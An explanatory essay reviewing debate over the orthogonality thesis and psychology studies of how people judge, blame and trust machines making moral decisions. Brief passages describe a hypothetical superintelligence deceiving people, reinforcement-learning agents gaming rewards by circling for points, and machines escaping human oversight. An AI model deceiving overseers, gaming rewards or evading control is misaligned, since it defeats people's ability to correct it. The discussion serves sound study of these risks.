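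Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A machine whose greatest wish is to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes twenty years to consult would paralyse any agent that had it. Setting such cases aside, he argues that anyone who rejects the rest of the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. They must also believe that the society couldn't organise itself to pursue that goal effectively. This is hard to accept, because human societies have pursued all sorts of aims very effectively, including terrible ones.

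In a note at the top of an early draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that he was arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". Myers and Everett's participants seem to share that instinct, but they haven't necessarily contradicted the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build, so it could be true even if smarter machines were usually more moral. To contradict it, a participant would have to say that a highly intelligent AI with bad goals could not exist, but the studies asked what people expected of one particular AI. Myers and Everett acknowledge that their participants may not reject the thesis in its strong form.

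In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. It might benefit from doing so, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argue that designers can't rely on any of these unless they work to bring it about. The first depends on people being able to monitor the machine and reward or punish it, which may be impossible if it is far more capable than they are.

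In a talk on the subject, Fox used people's treatment of horses to illustrate how little the stronger side's self-interest protects the weaker side. The writer Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, answers that the animal rights movement has been gaining influence even though horses still can't punish anyone. That's a fair reply, but the campaigners already felt some sympathy for animals, and a machine might have none for people. Cannon agrees that nobody should simply assume a superintelligence will be benevolent.

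### Can moral knowledge change a machine's goals?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds the paperclip story odd because the machine would have to understand moral philosophy better than any human to deceive people, yet would never use that understanding to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial," he writes, in a passage that *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes with approval. Aaronson also draws on history, arguing that the best German-speaking scientists mostly despised Nazism, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

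The historical argument is weak. Einstein and many of the other scientists who left were Jewish and had strong reasons to oppose the Nazis, regardless of their intelligence. Armstrong's own list of scientists who did evil includes the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis. Where knowledge does improve people, it may be because they already have some decent aims. One reader of the essay gives the example of a child who stops stealing after learning how much it hurts the victim, but a psychopath could learn the same fact and keep stealing.

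*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Leonard Dung, 2024) offers a better answer to Aaronson's puzzle about the machine that never questions its goal. The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be the best moral philosopher in the world and perfectly able to reconsider its goals. But it would usually have no reason to change them, because it would judge any change by the goals it already has. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants their team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting this, they might join the other side, which would be bad for the team, so wanting the team to win gives them a reason to keep wanting it. Bostrom mentions exceptions, including agents that adopt a new goal so that others will trust them and agents that already want to become more compassionate.

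Humans seem to revise their deepest aims. Dung suggests that our most basic drives, such as those for food and air, don't change, and that machines may differ from us anyway. The first suggestion isn't entirely convincing, since people have starved themselves for a cause. The second has some support from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. Developers can choose the reward almost freely, and the system gets better at obtaining it however pointless it is. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce an agent able to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, great ability would put some limits on a machine's goals.

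A more ambitious objection combines moral realism with a strong form of internalism. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Strong internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If both are right, and people can discover moral truths, then a superintelligence would discover them too and be at least somewhat motivated to act on them. *The Domain of Orthogonality* similarly argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large part of Bostrom's graph contains no possible agents.

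In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, so between about 7 and 41 per cent could hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share may be towards the lower end.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about how machines will behave. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice on right and wrong but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments and is perhaps using words like "ought" only to report what other people think. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then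 turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

A realist can answer that if this machine can't make genuine moral judgments, there are truths it doesn't grasp, so it isn't as intelligent as everyone supposed. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a mind that can work out calculus should also be able to work out that happiness is worth more than paperclips, and that if it were fully rational it would act accordingly. The essay borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Most people feel that his reasoning is faulty, not just that his tastes are unusual.

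Bostrom discusses the same man and draws the opposite conclusion. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning how to get his pain moved to a Tuesday. A machine that couldn't recognize moral truth could be just as effective. The two sides partly mean different things by "intelligence." Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who warn of human extinction from AI switch between the two meanings. In their view, the prediction that machines will escape human control relies on general intelligence of the human kind, which includes reflecting on one's goals, while the claim that such machines could have any goal treats intelligence as only skill at reaching goals. The criticism is reasonable, but a machine without the first kind of intelligence could still be dangerous if it were good enough at achieving its goals.

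*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the thesis. Its claim is that evolution shaped intelligence to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence is never free of values. That may be true of animals, but having values doesn't mean caring about others; a wolf's values don't include the welfare of sheep. The argument is a reason to doubt that a mind could care only about paperclips, but not a reason to expect it to be kind.

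### What would make the inference sound?

Anyone who concludes that a machine will be good just because it is intelligent assumes five things. There must be moral truths, or at least conclusions that any good enough reasoner would reach. The machine must find them, care about them, and care enough to give up its other aims. The morality it finds must also be good for people. Someone who gives each assumption an 80 per cent chance, supposing that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵).

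The claim that the machine will get better at moral reasoning is probably the easiest to defend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models already show a good understanding of morality, which makes them less likely to take a badly worded request in a disastrously literal way. This helps if the machine is trying to do what people want. Participants who expected OmegaAI's moral competence to rise with its intelligence therefore had fairly good reason to. Those who expected its moral motivation to rise too were relying on the claims that Dung and the realists dispute.

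People don't agree on what is right. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of people in India who are shocked that Westerners put their parents in retirement homes, and warns that some leading moral theories might be bad for humans if a machine adopted them. A machine might, for instance, decide to maximise total happiness even if that meant harming some people, and many people distrust even a human adviser who reasons like that. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that if there are objective moral values, an AI that is a genuine moral agent would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. Participants who called the brilliant OmegaAI trustworthy were probably imagining a machine with values closer to their own.

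An intelligent machine can still be good, because its developers can also train it to behave well. If the companies that build the most capable systems also put the most work into safety, then intelligence is a useful sign of good behaviour without causing it. Researchers can measure whether more capable models are better aligned with human values. But even if they are, that wouldn't justify the answers in the before-and-after studies, where participants knew only that a breakthrough had made the same OmegaAI more intelligent.

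## Why do people also expect machines to be cold?

Someone who expects a brilliant machine to be moral may still not want it deciding who gets parole. They might call it cold, which can mean at least three complaints: that a machine can't feel what is at stake, that it treats people as numbers, and that it would sacrifice one person to save several. Each complaint has its own evidence, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a program that expresses sympathy for someone could still ignore everything unusual about them.

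### A machine that cannot feel

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) reported nine studies with Americans and Canadians. In most of them, some participants read about a human who makes decisions that people's lives or freedom depend on, and others read about a computer that does. Participants then rated whether it was appropriate for the decision-maker to make these decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. The average of the three answers measures how permissible participants found it for the human or computer to decide.

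| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human, 1 to 5 | Computer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The gaps are large, with d at about 1.6 for driving and parole. The smallest, for the successful surgery, is 0.62. In the surgery and missile stories, the human and the computer made the same choice with the same result, so participants can't have been objecting only to a worse outcome. They may still have thought the computer got lucky.

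Participants saw almost no feeling in the computers. They rated the parole computer 1.20 out of 5 for experience (feeling) and 2.73 for agency (thinking and acting). Mediation analyses linked both ratings to the aversion, but how much feeling mattered seems to depend on the wording. In all three studies that described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having plenty, ratings of feeling accounted for more of the aversion than ratings of thinking. When the descriptions left compassion out, feeling accounted for slightly more in a missile study and much less for parole, and it could easily have contributed nothing for the successful surgery. So people may object as much to a machine that can't think a problem through as to one that can't feel. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) reports a compatible finding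 that people judged machines more like humans when they saw more agency in them, but not when they saw more experience.

Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion by giving the machine feelings, but this didn't work. Participants heard a recording of HealthComp, the computer in the surgery story, either saying flatly that it had no emotions or saying expressively that it could feel. The expressive version raised ratings of its ability to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility ratings hardly changed (2.29 and 2.43). The researchers suspect that an emotional machine unnerved people. Few participants may also have believed the recording, since 1.95 is still a low score.

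People were more willing to accept HealthComp when a doctor stayed in charge. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 wanted a doctor advised by HealthComp, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted HealthComp alone.

Evidence of skill also made people more willing to choose a machine, if they could compare it with a doctor. When the doctor and HealthComp each had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent of participants chose HealthComp, but 72 per cent did when its rate was 95 per cent. For most people, then, enough extra skill can outweigh a machine's lack of feeling. But participants who read about only one decision-maker did not find HealthComp significantly more acceptable at 95 per cent than at 75, even though they knew the average for doctors. A hospital that advertises only its program's success rate might therefore persuade few patients.

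Bigman and Gray did not include decisions without moral stakes, so these studies can't show that the aversion is specific to morality. People might be just as reluctant to let a computer choose their career.

### Patients and employees as numbers

Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge studied the second complaint among patients in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. They told one group that a doctor would make the diagnosis and another that a computer would, and said that the doctor and the computer had the same record of accuracy. Forty per cent of the first group signed up, compared with about 26 per cent of the second.

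Longoni and her colleagues attribute this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", people's worry that a machine will overlook what is distinctive about their case. People who saw themselves as more different from others resisted medical AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

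Calling care personalised doesn't give a computer feelings, so these patients apparently wanted it to consider more facts about them, whether or not it cared. They also seem to have assumed that a doctor would consider more, but a program that weighs forty facts about a patient may give more individual care than a hurried doctor who weighs five.

David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found a similar complaint about hiring, promotion and other personnel decisions. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People considered an algorithm's decision less fair than an identical decision by a human. They thought the algorithm was reductionist, meaning it left out context and qualities that are hard to quantify, and so relied on less accurate information. An applicant can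 therefore believe that an algorithm is unprejudiced and still consider it unfair.

The loan applicant who complains about "reducing a human being to a percentage" may mean that the percentage omits facts that would change the decision, which a lender could fix by collecting them. Or the applicant may mean that having one's life decided this way is demeaning, even if the decision is correct. More data won't satisfy the second objection, and might make things worse. The experiments by Newman and his colleagues mainly support the first interpretation.

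### A request for leniency

Bigman and Gray told participants in their parole study that parole decisions depend partly on a prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony. Suppose two prisoners committed the same crime and have the same record and statistical risk of reoffending. One weeps at his hearing and talks movingly about his daughter, while the other is just as sorry but mumbles. A program that considers only the record and the risk would give them the same score.

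The program ignored how the two prisoners spoke. The first calls it cold because his plea made no difference, and he thinks a decision-maker should respond to the person in front of it. The second calls it fair because he thinks like cases should be treated alike, and a human board might have preferred the better speaker. The first prisoner might change his mind if his victim testified in tears, because the program would ignore her too. People made a similar switch in the 2022 experiment on hiring, layoffs, admissions and loans, depending on whom the human's bias favoured.

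A program can be cold without being impartial, like the Finnish lender's points table. It can also apply a lenient rule impartially, such as giving every prisoner with a young child an earlier hearing. If remorse ought to count, a program that can't detect it misses relevant information, so the first prisoner's complaint is about accuracy as well as warmth.

People can dislike impartiality even when no machine is involved. In research separate from their OmegaAI studies, Myers and Everett (2025, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*) described an engineer named Janet who had planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but whose mother was lonely and stuck at home after an operation. They asked whether Janet should still go if that would make more people happier. In another dilemma, a man could give his savings to an effective malaria charity or help buy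 a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Only 22 per cent of answers to the two dilemmas favoured the impartial choice, while 67 per cent favoured helping the person closer to home. Most people would think a daughter heartless if she gave her mother's loneliness no extra weight, even though an official is just doing his job when he gives his own mother's application no preference.

Participants trusted both human and AI advisors less when the advisors recommended the impartial choice. This difference in trust disappeared once Myers and Everett took into account whether participants agreed with the advice. So people seemed to distrust these advisors mostly because they thought the advice was wrong, rather than because they thought it revealed a bad character.

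### One life for four

The third complaint is about utilitarian judgment, which means choosing the option with the best total outcome even when it harms someone. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) told participants about four miners on a runaway train heading for a wall. Some participants read about a human repairman, and others about an advanced robot, who could switch the train onto a side track, saving the four but killing a miner working there. In two experiments with 316 people in total, participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the human, but blamed him more for it than for doing nothing.

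"Expect" can mean predicting what a machine will do or believing what it ought to do. Malle and colleagues asked what a robot ought to do, and someone who thinks it ought to divert the train isn't complaining that it is cold. To make that complaint, people must predict that machines will sacrifice someone and also disapprove of it.

Myers and Everett tested both the prediction and the disapproval in Britain. When they told 1,030 people what an advisor had recommended and asked how surprising it was, participants expected more utilitarian advice from AI than from humans. In a later study, 377 people read about a gunman who orders a man named James to kill a random colleague. If James refuses, a bomb will kill the other five. In one variation a woman had to choose, and in another the bomb threatened about 1,000 people. One advisor always recommended the killing, one never did, one recommended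 it only to save the 1,000, and one recommended it only when a woman had to choose.

Myers and Everett then told participants that at least one of the advisors was an AI. When asked which was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 per cent picked the advisor who always recommended killing, about twice what random guessing would produce. The advisor who never recommended it was most often picked as the human, by 38.2 per cent. But in a smaller study without a consistently utilitarian advisor, participants thought the erratic one was most likely to be an AI. They may have been picking whichever advisor seemed least human.

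Participants also trusted both human and AI advisors less for utilitarian advice that made one person's death the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. In one study, this loss of trust was greater for human advisors after allowing for participants' own opinions. Participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones overall, with no clear sign that this depended on the advice. The belief that machines are utilitarian can therefore explain only part of the distrust, because participants trusted an AI less than a human even when it advised against sacrificing anyone.

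People don't always want robots to save the greatest number, either. The robot in the miners' story can do nothing, which lets participants compare killing with letting die. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the robot had to act and choose whom to rescue from an accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving the two people who had caused the accident.

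### Reminding people of the programmers

Someone designed the robot at the railway switch, even though it seems to act alone. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the miners' story to 1,002 American adults in August 2025. One group judged a repairman, a second judged a robot, a third judged the same robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it, and a fourth judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

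| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

When the story didn't mention programmers, participants judged the robot much like the repairman. The 5.6-point difference in the last column could be due to chance. But with about 250 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points in the other direction to 13 points, so the study doesn't rule out that people demand somewhat more of robots. Chen and Xie add that Malle and colleagues have since found similar norms for humans and robots across thirteen studies, although people still blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.

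Mentioning the engineers made participants less willing to accept the sacrifice. Compared with the share who thought the robot alone should divert the train, the share who thought the programmed robot should was 10.4 percentage points lower, and the share who thought the engineers should program it to was 13.4 points lower. Participants were also significantly less likely to call the sacrifice permissible for the programmed robot than for the repairman. The other differences from the repairman were not significant, though some were close. A majority in every group still favoured diverting the train.

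These results make it hard to say that people have one fixed moral standard for machines and another for humans. People judge the same robot differently depending on whether they think of it as acting independently or as carrying out a company's decision. Similarly, hiring algorithms provoked more outrage when they came from a sexist company. The robot finding also complicates the idea of the cold machine, since people seem to object more to a sacrifice when they remember that humans planned it.

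Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Participants may object to turning the choice into a rule, since a repairman chooses once, in an emergency, while engineers have time to think and decide for every future train. Or they may object to giving a machine such decisions at all. As one participant wrote, "Robots should not be making judgement calls on who should live or die." A language model that sorted participants' written reasons found this second objection in 7.6 per cent of answers about the robot, 12.4 per cent of answers about the programmed robot, and only 5.6 per cent of answers about the engineers. Support for the sacrifice was lowest for the engineers, so this objection can't explain the whole effect. The story also didn't specify whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data, and people might be more forgiving of a choice that nobody had spelled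 out.

In other situations, people may hold humans and machines to the same standard when assigning blame. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed both humans and autonomous machines more for violating a norm than for following it, and that the difference was about the same for each. When a human and a machine were both involved, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

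### Kind words with an AI label

People often find a chatbot's sympathy convincing if nobody tells them a chatbot wrote it, even though they expect machines to be cold. To find out why, researchers have to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label. They can collect replies to the same personal problem from people and from a chatbot, then randomly label each reply as written by a human or an AI. The results might look like these invented ratings of how understood readers felt, on a seven-point scale.

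| | Readers think a human wrote it | Readers think an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| A chatbot wrote it | 5.6 | 5.0 |

In this example, the chatbot's words add 0.6 points and the AI label subtracts 0.6. A researcher who compared only truthfully labelled replies would find that human and chatbot replies both score 5.0, and would miss the two effects.

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024) that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. Independent raters found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while humans gave more practical suggestions. Many people find it frustrating to describe a problem to a friend and immediately get advice.

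In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues tested the effect of the label alone (*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, 2025). Participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences and rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Participants who suspected that AI had helped write a human-labeled reply gave it lower ratings. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because "I feel for you" is false if the writer feels nothing, while a summary of someone's problem can be accurate whoever writes it.

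People don't always rate a reply as less compassionate than a human's when they know an AI wrote it. In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues had 556 people compare AI and human replies to descriptions of other people's experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and they still rated AI replies above human ones when they knew who had written each. These participants were bystanders, whereas Rubin's had described their own troubles. A bystander may judge how well a message is written, while the person in distress also wants somebody to care. An experiment could test this by showing the same labelled replies to both groups.

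Warmth may also suit some situations better than others. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study suggesting that people's trust in an AI's moral recommendations depends on how well its style fits the severity of the situation, not just on whether it seems friendly or logical.

### When people would rather not have a human there

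Sometimes people prefer a machine because they think it has no opinion of them. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer health-screening questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a computer controlled the interviewer, and others believed a human operator did. Those who thought it was a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression, and showed their sadness more intensely.

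Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn found the same relief among customers in *Robots Do Not Judge* (2023). People preferred a robot to a human when getting something embarrassing, such as medication for a sexually transmitted disease, because they felt less judged. But a more humanlike robot made them feel more judged than a machine-like one, so a pharmacy that gave its robot a human face to make it seem less cold might put these customers off.

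## When do these beliefs lead people to trust a machine?

A customer who buys embarrassing medication from a robot may trust it no more than they trust the pharmacist. Other people say they trust machines they never use. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that researchers often call trust. Perceived trustworthiness is a judgment about the machine, such as that it is accurate or honest. Trust is a willingness to rely on it when the outcome is uncertain. Trusting behaviour is what people do, such as taking its advice or letting it decide. All three can be high even when the machine is not trustworthy.

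### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether people rely on algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used forecasting tasks, such as predicting business students' performance from their applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make a series of forecasts and learned how each one turned out. Others made forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. All then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the model were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

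Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, forecast how popular songs would be, or predict how attracted one person would be to another. Participants gave an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

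weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 160 has a weight of advice of 10 / 20 = 0.5. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. Researchers whom Logg and her colleagues asked to predict the result had expected the opposite.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues complain in a footnote that others cite the aversion paper, by Dietvorst and colleagues, as though it measured how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about what people do after seeing an algorithm err. In most of its experiments, a majority of the participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose it.

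The studies also differed in the human alternative they offered. Appreciation weakened when Logg's participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. The follow-up paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites earlier studies in which people gave more weight to forecasts from experts than to those from algorithms. So people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess, but not to an expert's judgment or their own.

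*Algorithm Appreciation*, Boston University's summary of the research, suggests another difference. Earlier work on aversion focused on decisions people make for themselves, and people may feel more detached when the decision concerns somebody else. This would fit the finding that people's resistance to medical AI disappeared when the patient was somebody else, but Logg's experiments didn't test this explanation.

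Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Beliefs about machines may help explain why. In one of the experiments, participants thought the algorithm weighed information more consistently but humans were better at learning from mistakes. Someone who believes this has a reason to forgive the human, who may do better next time, but not the algorithm, which will presumably repeat its error. That is a poor reason to choose the human if the algorithm is still more accurate overall. The belief that machines are precise could also raise people's expectations before they see the machine work, making its first error more disappointing.

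### What the task seems to require

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, meaning that they depended on opinion or intuition rather than measurable facts. Their evidence came from four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

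When the researchers made a task sound more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it. Making algorithms seem more capable of humanlike feeling also increased their use for subjective tasks. By contrast, giving the surgical computer HealthComp an expressive voice made people hardly any more willing to let it decide. People may welcome a hint of feeling in a program that recommends jokes or films but find it irrelevant or unsettling in one that decides whether to operate on a child.

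Whether a task is objective or subjective doesn't fully explain when people trust algorithms. Predicting romantic attraction is highly subjective, yet Logg's participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice on it than to a person's. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out that millions of Americans use dating websites whose algorithms find them potential partners. Perhaps people treat attraction as a forecasting problem when they are asked for a number. Dating sites also leave the final choice to the user, who may not think of the algorithm as deciding anything.

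In the 2025 meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Xin Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and also think the task doesn't require personalisation, meaning attention to an individual's particular circumstances. They predict that people will prefer a human if either condition fails. They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, and found that people favoured AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans everywhere else (d = −0.50).

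Both preferences are modest on average. The meta-analysis also compares contexts that differ in many ways besides capability and personalisation, so the pattern supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Medicine, for instance, involves higher stakes than sorting parcels.

Patients stopped resisting medical AI once researchers described its care as personalised. Believing that a machine is impartial can either raise or lower trust, because a program that treats every applicant alike may strike one person as highly capable and another as unable to see what is special about their case.

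### Does it work, and is it good?

Questionnaires now often separate trust in a machine's performance from trust in its morals. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used such a scale to study flattering chatbots. Participants rated whether the AI was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous for performance trust, and whether it was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine and had integrity and goodwill for moral trust. The performance items resemble the popular picture of the logical machine, and several of the moral items describe qualities people think a machine without feelings lacks. None of the ten items mentions bias, so believing that machines are impartial could raise either score or neither.

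Claessens and Everett (2026) asked whether people's judgments of an AI system's performance and morality are related to their overall trust in it, using 20 different systems. As Everett and colleagues describe the results, both were positively related to trust, but performance was the stronger indicator for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. This makes sense, since a map app makes few moral choices, while accuracy is little reassurance if a drone targets the wrong people.

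However, these are correlations between ratings, and people who already trust a system may describe it as both capable and good. Many questionnaires make the problem worse by counting such descriptions as trust. One widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single score. If "reliable" is part of the definition of trust, a finding that perceived reliability predicts trust is partly circular. Experiments that change the description of the machine avoid some of this problem. In those by Myers and Everett, people saw OmegaAI as more trustworthy when it was described as more intelligent.

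A meta-analysis that Everett and colleagues cite likewise found that an AI's performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, though more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. In a survey of 48,340 people around the world, respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources. An average level of "trust in AI" is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will let a program screen their job application.

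Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask about moral trust in machines. They argue that trust depends on the other party's goodwill or sense of obligation, and a machine has neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. The public doesn't seem to agree. In another study that Everett and colleagues describe, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This finding concerns how people treat machines, so the philosophers could still be right about what trust requires.

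### Compared with whom?

People usually choose between a machine and a particular human, so a low opinion of the human can lead them to choose the machine as much as a high opinion of the machine can. In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan ran an online experiment in which participants earned money and then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute it among them. Over 60 per cent chose the algorithm, with their own earnings at stake. In the hiring study, by contrast, people considered the AI more impartial but mostly chose the manager.

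Chugunova and Luhan found that fear of a biased human did not drive participants' preference for the algorithm. Although participants preferred the algorithm, they rated redistribution by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and whether the division matched their own idea of fairness. They tolerated a division that followed some other recognisable principle, but reacted strongly against one that followed none. Participants therefore showed algorithm appreciation in their choices and aversion in their ratings, so a study that recorded only one of these would have missed the other.

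Reminding people that humans can be biased may make them see AI more favourably. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports an experiment within a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents rated how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring from AI and from human recruiters, with half rating AI first and half rating humans first. People who rated human recruiters first saw AI as less problematic, while those who rated AI first were more critical of humans.

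Nobody had told these respondents how well the AI worked. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that people who want the public to accept an AI system could talk about human failings instead of showing that the system is fair. The result also calls for caution with surveys such as the Ipsos one, in which more people trusted AI than trusted humans not to discriminate. The size of that gap could depend partly on which statement respondents read first. The Exeter experiment measured how much discrimination respondents expected, so it doesn't show that anyone would choose an AI recruiter.

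A low opinion of other people can also be a lasting trait. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) studied how people react when software decides which posts to remove. Some users think machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and others think machines can't make nuanced judgments. Users who distrusted other humans tended to take the more positive view. Fear of AI, political ideology and experience with technology also helped predict which view a user took.

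By contrast, Everett and colleagues report that people in England who are more inclined to trust other humans are also more inclined to trust automated technology, with a correlation of about 0.45. The link is weaker in Germany and Singapore. The two findings could both be right, because the correlation concerns how much people trust machines overall, while the beliefs that Molina and Sundar studied are partly comparisons with humans. Trusting people may trust both humans and machines, while someone who trusts neither much may still think that a machine is less likely than a human moderator to delete posts out of spite.

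### Moral advice

People think highly of AI's moral advice when they don't know where it came from, even though there are reasons to expect them to resist such advice from a machine. The task seems subjective, it often depends on someone's particular circumstances, and many people think that good judgment requires feeling.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues first asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and college-educated adults to explain why various actions were right or wrong. Some cases were easy, such as punching a delivery boy in the nose, and others were harder, such as wearing a ripped T-shirt to one's mother's funeral. Then 286 Americans compared ten pairs of answers, one from GPT-4 and one from a human in each pair, without being told that a computer had written any of them. According to Dolan's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers* (2024), the participants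 generally rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and rational.

When the researchers revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer, participants picked it out about 80 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent mentioned word choice as a clue, and as many mentioned length. Aharoni suspects that GPT-4's answers were recognisable because they were too good. Their fluency and thoroughness may also have made them recognisable, and participants may have mistaken these qualities for virtue. Participants admired the ten answers, but when asked about computers in general, they doubted that one could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence and were reluctant to ask an AI for moral advice.

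The human answers in that study came from ordinary adults, who may not have tried very hard. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) used a tougher comparison. Americans read dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column, and compared the columnist's replies with those of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This shows that the advice appealed to readers, who aren't necessarily good judges of whether it was right.

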